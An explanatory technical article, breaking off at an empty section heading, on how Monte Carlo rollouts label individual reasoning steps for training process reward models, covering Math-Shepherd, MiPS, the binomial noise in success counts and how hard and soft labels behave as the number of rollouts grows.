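# Labelling reasoning steps automatically with Monte Carlo rollouts

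## Steps, rollouts and the models trained on step labels

A large language model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers a mathematics problem. Researchers train other models, called reward models, to score that reasoning. A reward model that scores each line separately has to learn from solutions whose lines are already graded. A rollout label is a line's grade produced without a human grader. A language model finishes the solution many times from that line, and the grade depends on how often the attempts reach an answer already known to be correct. Researchers began using the technique for mathematical reasoning in 2023, though programs for board games had used the same principle since the 1980s.

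A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, but reasoning is easier to judge in larger units. A *step* is one segment of a written solution, usually a line or a paragraph, and the last step states the final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treated the model as a policy that takes the problem and the steps so far and returns the next step. A *prefix* is the problem together with the solution up to and including a given step. The *generator* is the model that wrote the solution.

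Where a step ends depends partly on formatting. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI fine-tuned their generator to start each step on a new line. Others split the text at blank lines, which is less reliable. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assembled a test set for finding errors and saw that some solutions broke into many fragments too short to be logically complete, while others packed several deductions into one paragraph. They had a language model redo the breaks before any annotator saw the text. The placement of breaks affects the labels because each step receives a single grade, however much reasoning it contains.

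### Outcome and process reward models

An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns to score a whole solution by whether its final answer is right, while a *process reward model* (PRM) learns to score each step. In the version by Uesato and colleagues, both models predict "correct" or "incorrect" after every step and differ only in their training labels. The ORM's label is the same for every step of a solution and records whether the final answer matched the *reference answer*, the known correct one. The PRM's label records whether the steps so far are correct. A program can produce the ORM's labels by comparing two answers, but the team had no reliable program for the PRM's labels and paid people to produce them.

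The usual training loss for a PRM is cross-entropy. If $y_t$ is the label of step $t$ and $r_t$ the model's score between 0 and 1, the loss at that step is

$$-y_t \log r_t - (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t).$$

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that the step label $y_t$ can be 0, 1 or any fraction in between, so a PRM can learn from graded labels as well as binary ones.

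Comparing whole solutions requires combining a PRM's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them. If each score is read as the probability that its step is correct given the steps before it, the product is the probability that every step is correct. Others take the lowest score. Five steps at 0.95 each give a product of 0.77 and a minimum of 0.95. If one of the five scores drops to 0.1, the product falls to 0.08 and the minimum to 0.1. Under either rule, a single bad step can give the whole solution a low score, but the product also penalises longer solutions.

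Step labels take more work to collect, but they help with credit assignment. A wrong final answer shows only that the solution contains an error, and the ORM has to infer the location from many such examples. On hard problems most sampled solutions contain an error, so one more "incorrect" label adds little information. A step label gives the location directly. Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions to each problem from MATH, a competition-mathematics dataset, and had each reward model pick one. The PRM's picks were correct on 78.2% of problems, the ORM's on 72.4%, and a majority vote over final answers on 69.6%. The two models' training sets were not comparable, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment that changed only the form of supervision, with the large PRM replacing human labellers, and step labels again gave better results.

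The PRM's advantage over the ORM nearly disappears on grade-school problems. Uesato and colleagues got a final-answer error of 14.1% when a PRM chose among solutions and 14.8% when an ORM did. They were surprised to find that their ORM's predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference between the two studies mostly to scale, since a small amount of step supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and a larger amount of step supervision performs better.

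### What step labels are for

The simplest use of a PRM is *best-of-N selection*, which means sampling N finished solutions to a problem and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest.

A PRM can also guide the generator while it writes a solution. In one set-up, Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest PRM score, and repeated this until a final answer appeared or the solution reached 15 steps. Beam search does the same with several partial solutions at once. This kind of search can do worse than reranking whole solutions. In early trials, the same team found that reranking after every step raised the final-answer error by one or two percentage points.

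The third use is reinforcement learning, where the score becomes a reward and training adjusts the generator to increase it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formally contrasts outcome rewards with step-level rewards. Under an outcome reward, the last token receives the whole reward $R(x,y)$ for problem $x$ and response $y$, and every earlier token receives zero. Under a step-level reward, the final token of each step $k$ receives its own reward $R_k$, and the total is the sum over steps. Step-level rewards therefore provide a signal earlier and more often. *Recycling Failures* (2026) also uses a PRM in training, but in a more targeted way, locating the faulty steps in reasoning and building the training signal around them.

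Choosing among complete solutions requires only a decent ranking, and errors in individual step scores may cancel out. Step-by-step search and step-level rewards use each score as it is produced, so they are more sensitive to those errors.

### Human labels and the first error

The largest early collection of human step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released with their study. It has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to only 12,000 problems. About 95% of the labels came from the second phase. The team admitted people to that phase only if they had labelled 30 test questions and agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. It kept checking their work during the phase and removed those whose quality fell too far.

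Human labelling gets more difficult as the problems get harder. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, gave them reference solutions, and assigned three people to each solution. If the three disagreed, they added a fourth and a fifth. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five agreed. Among the retained solutions to Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH that contained errors, the first three annotators had agreed in only 47.8% of cases. *ScalePRM* (2025) still identifies reliance on human annotation or known answers as the main bottleneck for step-level supervision. Rollout labels remove the need for human annotation but still require known answers.

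Labelling a solution takes less work than it seems to because it can stop at the *first error*, the earliest step that is not valid. Suppose a step computes $x = 2$ where the right value is 3. The algebra after it may be flawless but still use the wrong number. Zheng and colleagues, who give this example, regard the correctness of such later steps as ambiguous, and there is no obvious way to settle it. Little is lost by leaving those steps unlabelled. Finding the first error takes a human about as much work as judging the whole solution without an answer key, because both require checking whether the solution contains a mistake.

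Papers differ in how they treat the steps after the first error. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark only the first major mistake, then labelled the steps before it correct and the rest incorrect. Lightman and colleagues supervised their PRM only up to the first incorrect step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, did the same with rollout labels, deleting every step after the first one labelled 0. In each case a solution of $n$ steps has only $n+1$ possible annotations, one for each place the first error might be and one for "no error". OmegaPRM, a method from 2024, uses this to find the first error by binary search.

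### Counting successes instead of asking a person

A language model, the *completer*, continues a prefix until it reaches a final answer. Each continuation is a *rollout*. The procedure samples N rollouts and counts the number, K, whose final answers match the reference answer. If seven of eight rollouts succeed, the last step of the prefix probably left the solution on track. If none succeeds, that step may have introduced an error. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) brought this procedure to mathematical reasoning and defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. The completer may be the generator itself or a different model.

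What the count estimates is the *success probability*. Write $x$ for the problem, $s_1,\dots,s_t$ for the steps so far, $a^*$ for the reference answer and $\pi$ for the completer. Then

$$q_t = \Pr_{\tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,\, s_1,\dots,s_t)}\big[\text{answer}(\tau) = a^*\big],$$

where $\tau$ is a rollout. With independent rollouts, K follows a binomial distribution with parameters N and $q_t$, and the fraction K/N is an unbiased estimate of $q_t$. A *rollout label* is any step label computed from K and N. Using K/N itself as the training target gives a *soft label*. A *hard label* is 1 or 0, and in the commonest version it is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds.

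A step's success probability $q_t$ is defined only for a particular completer $\pi$, meaning a model and its sampling settings. The same line of algebra can have a $q_t$ near 1 for a strong completer and near 0 for a weak one.

A *valid step* is true and follows from the problem and the earlier steps, whatever happens afterwards, so validity doesn't depend on a completer. The *ProcessBench* annotators looked for miscalculations, bad deductions, misapplied concepts and missing justifications, none of which depends on how the solution ends.

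Since rollouts measure $q_t$ and the trainer of a PRM wants validity, the label can be wrong in two directions. A *false positive* is an invalid step that the rollouts label correct, and a *false negative* is a valid step that they label incorrect. Take a baker who fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 50. The step "12 × 8 = 86" is invalid. A completer may nonetheless redo the multiplication in its next line, get 96, and finish with the right answer of 46, and under the usual hard label one such recovery is enough for a false positive. The step "12 × 8 = 96" is valid, but if a very weak completer botches the subtraction in all of its rollouts, the step gets a 0. (Both Lightman and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use "false positive" for something else, a whole solution that reaches the right answer by incorrect reasoning.)

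### Where the idea comes from

Game programs have to estimate how good a position is because they can rarely search to the end of the game. Abramson and Korf (1987), in *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions*, proposed defining a position's value as the expected payoff if both sides played at random from there on, and estimated it by sampling random endings. In Othello, with neither side looking ahead, a player that used this sampling beat a standard hand-designed evaluator 48 games to 2. However, it often needed an hour for a move that took its opponent less than two seconds. Abramson and Korf therefore fitted a fast scoring formula to the sampled values, and it played as well as a formula whose weights an expert had chosen. Training a PRM on rollout labels follows the same plan, since researchers do the slow sampling once and then train a fast model on the results.

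The word "rollout" comes from backgammon, where it means playing a position out many times with different dice rolls. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 2025; a 1996 conference paper that later reappeared online) used a fixed program to choose both sides' moves and averaged the results. Good backgammon moves often differ in value by only about 0.01 points, and telling them apart took on the order of 10,000 trials per candidate move. In 2006, Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* combined this kind of evaluation with a growing search tree, giving more simulations to moves that had done well so far. His program won a computer Go tournament on the small 9 × 9 board. *Math-Shepherd* cites Monte Carlo tree search as its inspiration.

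Using game playouts to label reasoning steps changes what the estimate is supposed to mean. In a game, a playout is meant to estimate the value of a position, which depends on who wins. Abramson and Korf knew that this estimate can be poor because random players are imperfect, but they argued that a strong position should be easier for any player to win. Rollouts from a step in a proof or calculation also estimate a result, but the trainer then uses that estimate in place of a judgment about whether the step is correct. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the difference between a value model, which predicts future success, and a PRM, which is supposed to evaluate the current step.

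### Two ways to test a process reward model

Most early work tested PRMs by Best-of-N selection. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from one generator across seven benchmarks, multiplied the step scores within each solution, and counted how often the top-scoring solution had the right final answer. Majority voting over the eight answers, which needs no reward model, averaged 66.2%. At least one of the eight was right in 74.7% of cases, so selecting with a PRM could improve on voting by at most 8.5 points.

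Best-of-N checks only the final answer, so it gives full credit for choosing a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. Such solutions are common on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues had annotators read solutions with correct final answers, and the annotators found errors in 3.5% of solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of solutions to Omni-MATH problems.

*ProcessBench* tests error-finding directly. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve different generators to problems from four sources, ranging from grade-school to Olympiad level. The model under test must identify the first error or report that there is none. A PRM outputs scores, so the tester has to convert them into one of these answers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) follows a common rule of treating the first step that scores below 0.5 as the predicted error and a solution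 with no such step as correct. For PRMs whose scores were on other scales, Zheng and colleagues in *ProcessBench* picked the threshold that worked best on the grade-school problems and used it for all four sources.

The benchmark then computes two accuracies. One, $a$, is the share of flawed solutions in which the model names exactly the right step; flagging step 4 when the first error is in step 3 earns nothing. The other, $b$, is the share of flawless solutions that the model passes as flawless. The F1 score is their harmonic mean,

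$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

calculated separately for each of the four problem sources and then averaged. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. A model that never flags anything has $b = 100\%$ and $a = 0$, and its F1 is 0. One PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data came close to this on Omni-MATH, passing 95.0% of the flawless solutions and locating the error in 4.0% of the flawed ones. Its F1 was 7.7, where a plain average would have given 49.5.

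## Labelling every step: the Math-Shepherd procedure

*Math-Shepherd* labels steps in the most direct way, running the same number of rollouts from every step of every solution. Later methods build on this procedure but change how many rollouts to run, where to start them, or how to turn the rollout results into labels.

### From problems to labels

The procedure starts with a set of problems and their final answers. Wang and colleagues took theirs from the training sets of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and MATH. Zhang and colleagues, who repeated the procedure on a larger scale, used about 500,000 problems.

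A generator then writes several solutions to each problem. Some should be wrong, because a PRM needs to learn from both good and bad steps. Wang and colleagues trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters for one pass over the training problems, sampled 15 solutions per problem from each, and dropped the duplicates. Zhang and colleagues collected six to eight solutions per problem from a mixture of models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Argilla's *Create datasets to train a Process Reward Model using Math-Shepherd*, a tutorial for an open-source version of the pipeline, suggests using a weaker model to get both good and bad solutions.

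Next, a program splits each solution into steps. Zhang and colleagues split at blank lines. Splitting at every line break can produce steps that are too small, so *GenPRM* (2025) starts each response with "Step 1:" and lets the generator number the steps that follow. It isn't clear how much tidy breaks matter for training. The OmegaPRM paper, *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), notes that many breaks in the *Math-Shepherd* data lack coherence. Its method still treats any run of consecutive tokens as a step, on the hypothesis that a PRM can learn without meaningful breaks.

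The completer writes $N$ continuations of each prefix. It has to sample with some randomness, or all $N$ would be identical. After the last step there is nothing left to complete, so $K$ is $N$ if the solution's own answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A solution with $T$ steps therefore needs $(T-1) \times N$ rollouts, which is 80 for an 11-step solution with $N=8$.

A program compares each rollout's final answer with the reference answer and counts the matches. With $K_t$ as the count for step $t$, the soft and hard labels are

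$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{K_t}{N}, \qquad y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } K_t \ge 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } K_t = 0.\end{cases}$$

The last stage is training the PRM, which reads the problem and the solution and outputs a score $r_t$ at the end of each step. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss between the scores and the labels, summed over the steps. The loss at each step is smallest when $r_t$ equals the label, so a PRM trained on soft labels learns to predict a success rate, and one trained on hard labels learns to predict whether any of N rollouts would succeed.

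Wang and colleagues chose hard labels for convenience. They used two special tokens to stand for "has potential" and "no potential", so the PRM could learn by ordinary next-token prediction with no change to its architecture. Zhang and colleagues instead replaced the model's output layer with a small one that produces a single number. They used cross-entropy loss for hard labels and mean squared error for soft ones.

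### An example with twelve pens

A customer buys twelve pens at 3 dollars each, gets 25% off, and then uses a 5-dollar voucher. The full price is 36 dollars, the discount is 9, and the customer pays 22. Suppose a generator gets the discount wrong and ends at 23. The table lists its four steps and how many of eight rollouts from each step succeed. The success counts are invented for illustration. Step 4 already states a wrong answer, so it counts as 0 out of 8.

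| Step | Text | Successes in 8 rollouts (invented) | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 3 = 36 | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2 | 25% of 36 is 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 36 − 8 = 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 − 5 = 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After step 1, one rollout introduces an error and the other seven reach 22. After step 2, six rollouts use the wrong discount, but two recalculate it as 9 and reach the correct answer. Step 3 gives a discounted price of 28, and no rollout after it recalculates that price.

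The hard labels therefore place the first error at step 3, where the subtraction is correct. The mistake is in step 2, which the hard labels wrongly mark as correct (a false positive). A PRM that learned this pattern and flagged step 3 would get no credit on *ProcessBench*, which requires the exact step. The soft labels are more informative here because their largest fall, from 0.875 to 0.25, comes at step 2.

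A wrong label also penalises a PRM for scoring a step correctly. Suppose the PRM scores the four steps 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and is right to score step 2 low. Its loss under the hard labels is 1.93 (using natural logarithms), and step 2 alone contributes 1.61. Raising the score of step 2 to 0.9 would cut the total to 0.42, so training pushes the PRM towards accepting "25% of 36 is 8". One such example does little harm among hundreds of thousands, but if completers often recover from the same kind of mistake, the PRM will learn to give steps containing it high scores.

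### What the procedure needs

The procedure needs a correct reference answer and a program, the matcher, that checks whether a rollout's answer is the same as the reference. The matcher has to treat different notations for the same number, such as "1/2", "0.5" and "\frac{1}{2}", as equal.

Matchers built from hand-written rules rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a correct one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular matchers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the matchers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. That share also fell as the models producing the answers got stronger, because stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers.

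Many of the failures have nothing to do with mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and checked whether four common matcher configurations still accepted them. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. For the default configuration of one widely used library, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures, so adding a full stop to a correct answer could be enough to get it rejected. One matcher also accepted wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. For example, it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000.

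How much this damages rollout labels depends on whether the rejections are scattered or clustered. If seven of eight rollouts are correct and the matcher independently rejects each correct answer with probability 0.14, it will reject all seven about once in a million cases. The hard label therefore almost never changes, while the soft label drops from 0.875 to about 0.75 on average. But if the matcher cannot parse the reference answer at all, it rejects every rollout from every step, so each solution to that problem appears to go wrong at step 1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites evidence that suggests clustering: a correlation of 0.53 between the matcher's failures on eight rollouts of the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. A sensible precaution is to inspect any problem on which every rollout fails before using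 its labels.

The reference answer can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected answers a matcher had marked incorrect and found that 16.4% were right, because the reference was incomplete or the matcher had missed an equivalence. Some pipelines don't use a human-made reference. In Argilla's tutorial, a language model writes the reference solution, and in the larger of its two examples the same model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, also writes the solutions and the rollouts. If that model consistently makes the same mistake, the pipeline counts rollouts that repeat it as successes and those that avoid it as failures.

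An answer should also be hard to guess. On a yes-or-no question, a completer that guesses at random has a 99.6% chance of getting at least one of eight rollouts right, so nearly every step would get a hard label of 1.

These requirements rule out a lot of reasoning. Within mathematics, proofs are the clearest case. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that rewards based on a final answer do not apply to theorem proving, where the task is to produce a derivation. A written proof ends with the statement to be proved whether or not the argument works, so comparing last lines would count bad proofs as successes. Shao and colleagues instead had experts score complete proofs and trained a model to predict the scores. Proofs in a formal language such as Lean are an exception in principle, because a program can check them without a reference answer. But Gupta and Joshi note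 that the program only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not capture the intended problem.

Open-ended tasks have the same difficulty, because an essay or a piece of advice has no single final answer to compare. The OmegaPRM paper lists this as a limitation of its method. The procedure also can't label attempts at an unsolved problem, since nobody knows the answer.

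### Results in selection and reinforcement learning

For *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues used LLemma-7B, an open model trained for mathematics, as the completer and set $N = 8$. They labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

To test the resulting PRMs, they sampled 256 solutions to each test problem and used a reward model to select one, taking each solution's lowest step score as its overall score. They repeated this with three generators and averaged over three sets of samples. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. MATH500 is a set of 500 test problems from MATH.

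| Generator | Test set | Majority vote | ORM | PRM | PRM with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.4 |
| LLaMA2-70B | MATH500 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 | 45.2 |
| LLemma-34B | GSM8K | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 89.7 |
| LLemma-34B | MATH500 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-67B | MATH500 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 48.1 |

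The last column combines the PRM with voting by adding up the PRM scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and choosing the answer with the largest total. This improved results on MATH500 but worsened them on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues suggest that adding voting makes selection worse when the reward model is already good enough for the task.

Used on its own, the PRM beat both the ORM and the majority vote in all six rows. Its lead over the ORM was 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K and 1.7 to 4.1 points on MATH500. Because the two reward models learned from the same sampled solutions, the comparison isolates the effect of the labels fairly well. The smaller leads are weak evidence individually, since one point on MATH500 is five problems, but all six favor the PRM.

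Wang and colleagues also compared their PRM with one trained on PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset, and theirs selected better solutions on MATH. They attributed this to their dataset being four times larger and to its solutions coming from models similar to the ones under test, whereas GPT-4 had written the solutions in PRM800K. The result therefore does not show that a rollout label is better than a human label on the same step, and human labels did better in later tests of error-finding.

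For reinforcement learning, the team used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that trains a generator to earn more reward while limiting how much each update changes it. The PRM supplied a reward after every step. Writing one solution per problem, Mistral-7B improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an ORM supplying a single reward at the end, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%. A simpler method, in which the model samples its own solutions and trains on the correct ones, gave 79.0% and 29.9%. The three methods ranked in the same order on the weaker LLaMA2-7B, with smaller gaps on MATH.

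The PRM was less useful for selecting solutions from the generator it had helped to train. On MATH500, choosing by PRM score alone solved 41.1% of problems, against 42.3% for a majority vote. On GSM8K, the PRM still did better, solving 88.4% against 87.4%. The team's explanation is that the original PRM was no longer strong enough to judge the improved generator. That would be a reason to relabel steps and retrain the PRM as the generator improves.

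### The check on 160 steps

To measure how often the rollout labels are right, Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K training problems by hand and compared the two sets of labels. The hard labels were 86% accurate with LLaMA2-70B as the completer and $N=4$, and 85.0% accurate with a 13-billion-parameter completer. Two earlier automatic methods were less accurate on the same steps. One accepted a step if a language model classified it as matching a step in the reference solution, and was right 61.3% or 75.6% of the time, depending on the model. The other compared the numbers in the steps and was right 75.0% of the time.

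The accuracy of the hard labels fell as N grew beyond 4. The team suspected false positives, since each extra rollout is another chance to reach the correct answer after a wrong step. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as N increased. In the paper's limitations section, the team writes that label quality improves with N, which fits the soft labels but not the hard labels they used for training.

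Larger completers also produced better labels, as did completers that had already trained on the questions. When the team removed the questions behind the 160 steps from LLaMA2-70B's training data, its labels became markedly worse. Wang and colleagues concluded that a completer should see the questions in advance. A possible drawback is that a completer that remembers an answer may reach it even from a wrong step.

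A sample of 160 steps is too small to show much more than that most labels were right. An accuracy of 86% means about 22 wrong labels, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 80% to 91%, or wider if several steps came from the same problem. The one-point difference between the 70B and 13B completers is small compared with the width of that interval. Overall accuracy also depends on how many of the steps were valid. If 80% of them were, a method that labelled every step as correct would score 80% without finding any errors.

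The sample was also easier than most of the data. All 160 steps came from grade-school problems, while more than half of the labelled solutions were to competition problems from MATH. A 70-billion-parameter completer with four rollouts achieved the 86%, but a 7-billion-parameter completer with eight rollouts produced the dataset. The 86% is the best result from a favourable setting, so it is weak evidence of the labels' accuracy on MATH.

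### MiPS, the parallel proposal

*Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) appeared two months after *Math-Shepherd* and presented nearly the same idea under the name Model-induced Process Supervision (MiPS). The two teams worked independently. MiPS also samples completions from every step and counts the correct ones, but it differs in its choice of completer, its labels and how it uses the scores.

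The MiPS experiments used one model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, as both generator and completer. The team called this the most challenging case, because a more capable completer would produce less noisy labels. They ran 8 rollouts per step for MATH and 32 for GSM8K and MBPP, a set of entry-level Python exercises. Each line counted as one step, so for MATH the team had GPT-4 rewrite the reference solutions with one step per line and fine-tuned the generator to follow that format.

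The MiPS team trained on soft labels and argued that these call for a different way of combining step scores. An imperfect completer often fails from a perfectly good step, so soft labels tend to underestimate early steps. Suppose a correct solution to a hard problem has a soft label of 0.1 after its first step because few rollouts get through the rest. Taking the minimum would give the whole solution 0.1. The team therefore preferred rules that give more weight to high scores, such as the maximum or the sum of the log-odds,

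$$\max_t r_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_t \log\frac{r_t}{1-r_t}.$$

With the maximum, a correct solution should score higher than an incorrect one, because its last step has a soft label of 1. However, one good step is enough to give a bad solution a high score. In the pens example, a solution with the wrong answer would get 0.875, the score of step 1. The MiPS team found that predicted scores for early steps were usually low and rarely determined the maximum.

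In a smaller experiment on GSM8K, the team tried soft and hard labels with both the minimum and the maximum, using three 7-billion-parameter models. Soft labels worked better with the maximum and hard labels with the minimum. Soft labels with the maximum beat *Math-Shepherd*'s combination of hard labels and the minimum by 2.3, 1.6 and 1.1 points on the three models. Either kind of label can do better depending on the scoring rule, so the label and the rule have to be chosen together.

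MiPS beat an outcome model at selecting solutions by 0.67 points on GSM8K, 4.16 on MATH and 0.92 on MBPP. The team gave the outcome model extra solutions to train on, because step labels provide more training signal per solution. On MATH, however, MiPS did worse than a majority vote, which the team attributed to its reward model being smaller than the generator. The *Math-Shepherd* experiments support that explanation, since a small reward model scoring a larger generator's solutions also did worse than voting there.

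On most of the tests, adding the scores of the last few steps improved selection, but adding earlier ones made it worse. On MBPP, selecting by the sum of log-odds over all steps solved 54.2% of problems, compared with 56.8% for the outcome model and 57.8% for the sum over only the last three steps. The MiPS team's explanation is that rollouts from an early step still have to solve most of the problem, so their success is weaker evidence about that step.

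MBPP also shows how the procedure extends beyond mathematics. A programming exercise has no single correct program to match, so the MiPS team ran each completed program on hidden tests and counted it as a success if it passed. These tests err in the opposite direction from answer matchers, by accepting wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the original MBPP tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a more thorough set of tests rejected. The study's author inspected some of those accepted programs and found that only about half were really wrong. A lenient test raises K after a faulty line of code, and under the usual hard label one undeserved pass is enough to mark that line correct.

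## How many rollouts to run and how to turn the count into a label

Most of the pipelines described so far run eight rollouts per step. Another eight from the same prefix would probably give a different count, because the completer samples at random. The number of rollouts determines how much the count varies, and the labelling rule determines how that variation affects the PRM.

### The count as a binomial draw

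Each rollout from step $t$ succeeds with probability $q_t$. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, one rollout has mean $q_t$ and variance $q_t(1-q_t)$. The variances of independent rollouts add up, so the total count K has variance $Nq_t(1-q_t)$. Dividing K by N divides its variance by $N^2$. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the fraction K/N and the true $q_t$, is the square root of what remains:

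$$\text{SE}\left(\frac{K}{N}\right) = \sqrt{\frac{q_t(1-q_t)}{N}}.$$

At $q_t = 0.5$, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.18 with eight rollouts and 0.06 with 64. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. The error is largest at $q_t = 0.5$ and shrinks as $q_t$ approaches 0 or 1. With eight rollouts, it is 0.11 at $q_t = 0.1$.

A standard error of 0.18 is large for a training label. If the completer succeeds exactly half the time, eight rollouts give three, four or five successes in 71% of cases. In the other 29%, the soft label is at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. Comparing two steps is even less reliable because both estimates are noisy. The difference between the estimates for two such steps has a standard error of 0.25, so a fall of that size from one step to the next is weak evidence that the second step lowered the chance of success.

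*Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that K/N has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate based on the same N outcomes. A more precise estimate therefore needs more rollouts or another source of information.

Some of the noise in soft labels averages out during training. When a PRM cannot distinguish between several prefixes, its cross-entropy loss is lowest if its score equals the average of their labels, and random errors tend to cancel in an average. In principle, even one rollout per step could be enough. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes one such method, which labels every step by whether the solution's final answer is correct, as in ORM training. If the generator is also the completer, the rest of the solution after each prefix counts as one rollout from that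 prefix. This method needs no extra sampling, but according to the paper its estimates are less accurate than those from repeated sampling.

### More rollouts make hard labels more lenient

Averaging does not help hard labels in the same way, because their expected value changes with N. A hard label is 0 only if every rollout fails, which happens with probability $(1-q_t)^N$. Therefore

$$\Pr(y_t^{\text{hard}} = 1) = 1-(1-q_t)^N.$$

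The table shows this probability for four values of $q_t$, next to the standard error of the soft label at $q_t = 0.5$.

| Rollouts N | Standard error of K/N at q = 0.5 | Hard label is 1, q = 0.01 | q = 0.05 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 4% | 19% | 34% | 76% |
| 8 | 0.18 | 8% | 34% | 57% | 94% |
| 16 | 0.13 | 15% | 56% | 81% | 99.7% |
| 32 | 0.09 | 28% | 81% | 97% | over 99.9% |
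| 64 | 0.06 | 47% | 96% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Extra rollouts make soft labels more accurate, but they also make hard labels more likely to be 1. If the completer succeeds from a step one time in ten, the step has a 34% chance of being labelled 1 with four rollouts and a 97% chance with 32. For any $q_t$ above zero, this chance approaches 100% as N grows. A completer that samples from its full distribution gives every possible text some probability, so with enough rollouts even a nonsensical step would count as correct.

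A hard label works like a blurred cut-off on $q_t$ that falls as N grows. The label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when $q_t = 1-2^{-1/N}$, which is roughly $0.69/N$, so the cut-off is about 0.16 with four rollouts, 0.08 with eight and 0.04 with 16. Two datasets with "at least one success" labels can therefore have quite different cut-offs if they use different numbers of rollouts. The falling cut-off is also consistent with Math-Shepherd's hard labels being most accurate at N = 4.

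More leniency helps valid steps in very hard problems get the right label, but it also produces more false positives among invalid steps that the completer occasionally repairs. If a step of either kind has $q_t = 0.1$, going from eight rollouts to 32 raises its chance of being labelled correct from 57% to 97%. Whether the labels improve overall depends on which kind of step is more common at low success rates.

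One response is to run more rollouts on harder problems. *GenPRM* sets N by how often the completer solves the problem from scratch: 128 rollouts per step if the rate is below 0.1, 32 if it is 0.9 or higher, and 64 in between. A valid step with $q_t = 0.05$ gets a hard label of 1 only 34% of the time with eight rollouts, but almost always with 128. The OmegaPRM paper, *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, instead drops training problems on which 32 rollouts all succeed or all fail, then uses eight rollouts per prefix on the rest.

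VisualPRM400K, a dataset of solutions to problems that include images, shows how lenient hard labels are in practice. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a version with about 565,000 solutions and 3.17 million steps, with 16 rollouts per step. Under the any-success rule, only 3.57% of the steps get a 0. The average success rate is 0.86, so most steps may well be valid, but some get a 1 with only one or two successes in 16 rollouts.

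To test whether those weak 1s matter, the team trained PRMs on different quarters of the data and evaluated them against human step labels. One quarter held the solutions with the lowest average success rates, and 12.6% of its steps were labelled 0. For another, the team favoured solutions that contained both labels. This mixed quarter had slightly fewer 0s (11.0%) but a higher average success rate (0.72 against 0.60). Both quarters produced better PRMs than a random quarter, and the mixed quarter produced the best. Li and colleagues conclude that a 1 based on very few successes acts like a flipped label, since those successes often come from luck or a later correction. They then ranked solutions higher if their labels were more mixed and their positive steps had higher success rates. Training on the top 10% matched training on the full dataset. Hard labels therefore discard information in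 the count that is useful even to a team that trains on them.

### Thresholds, preferences and relative change

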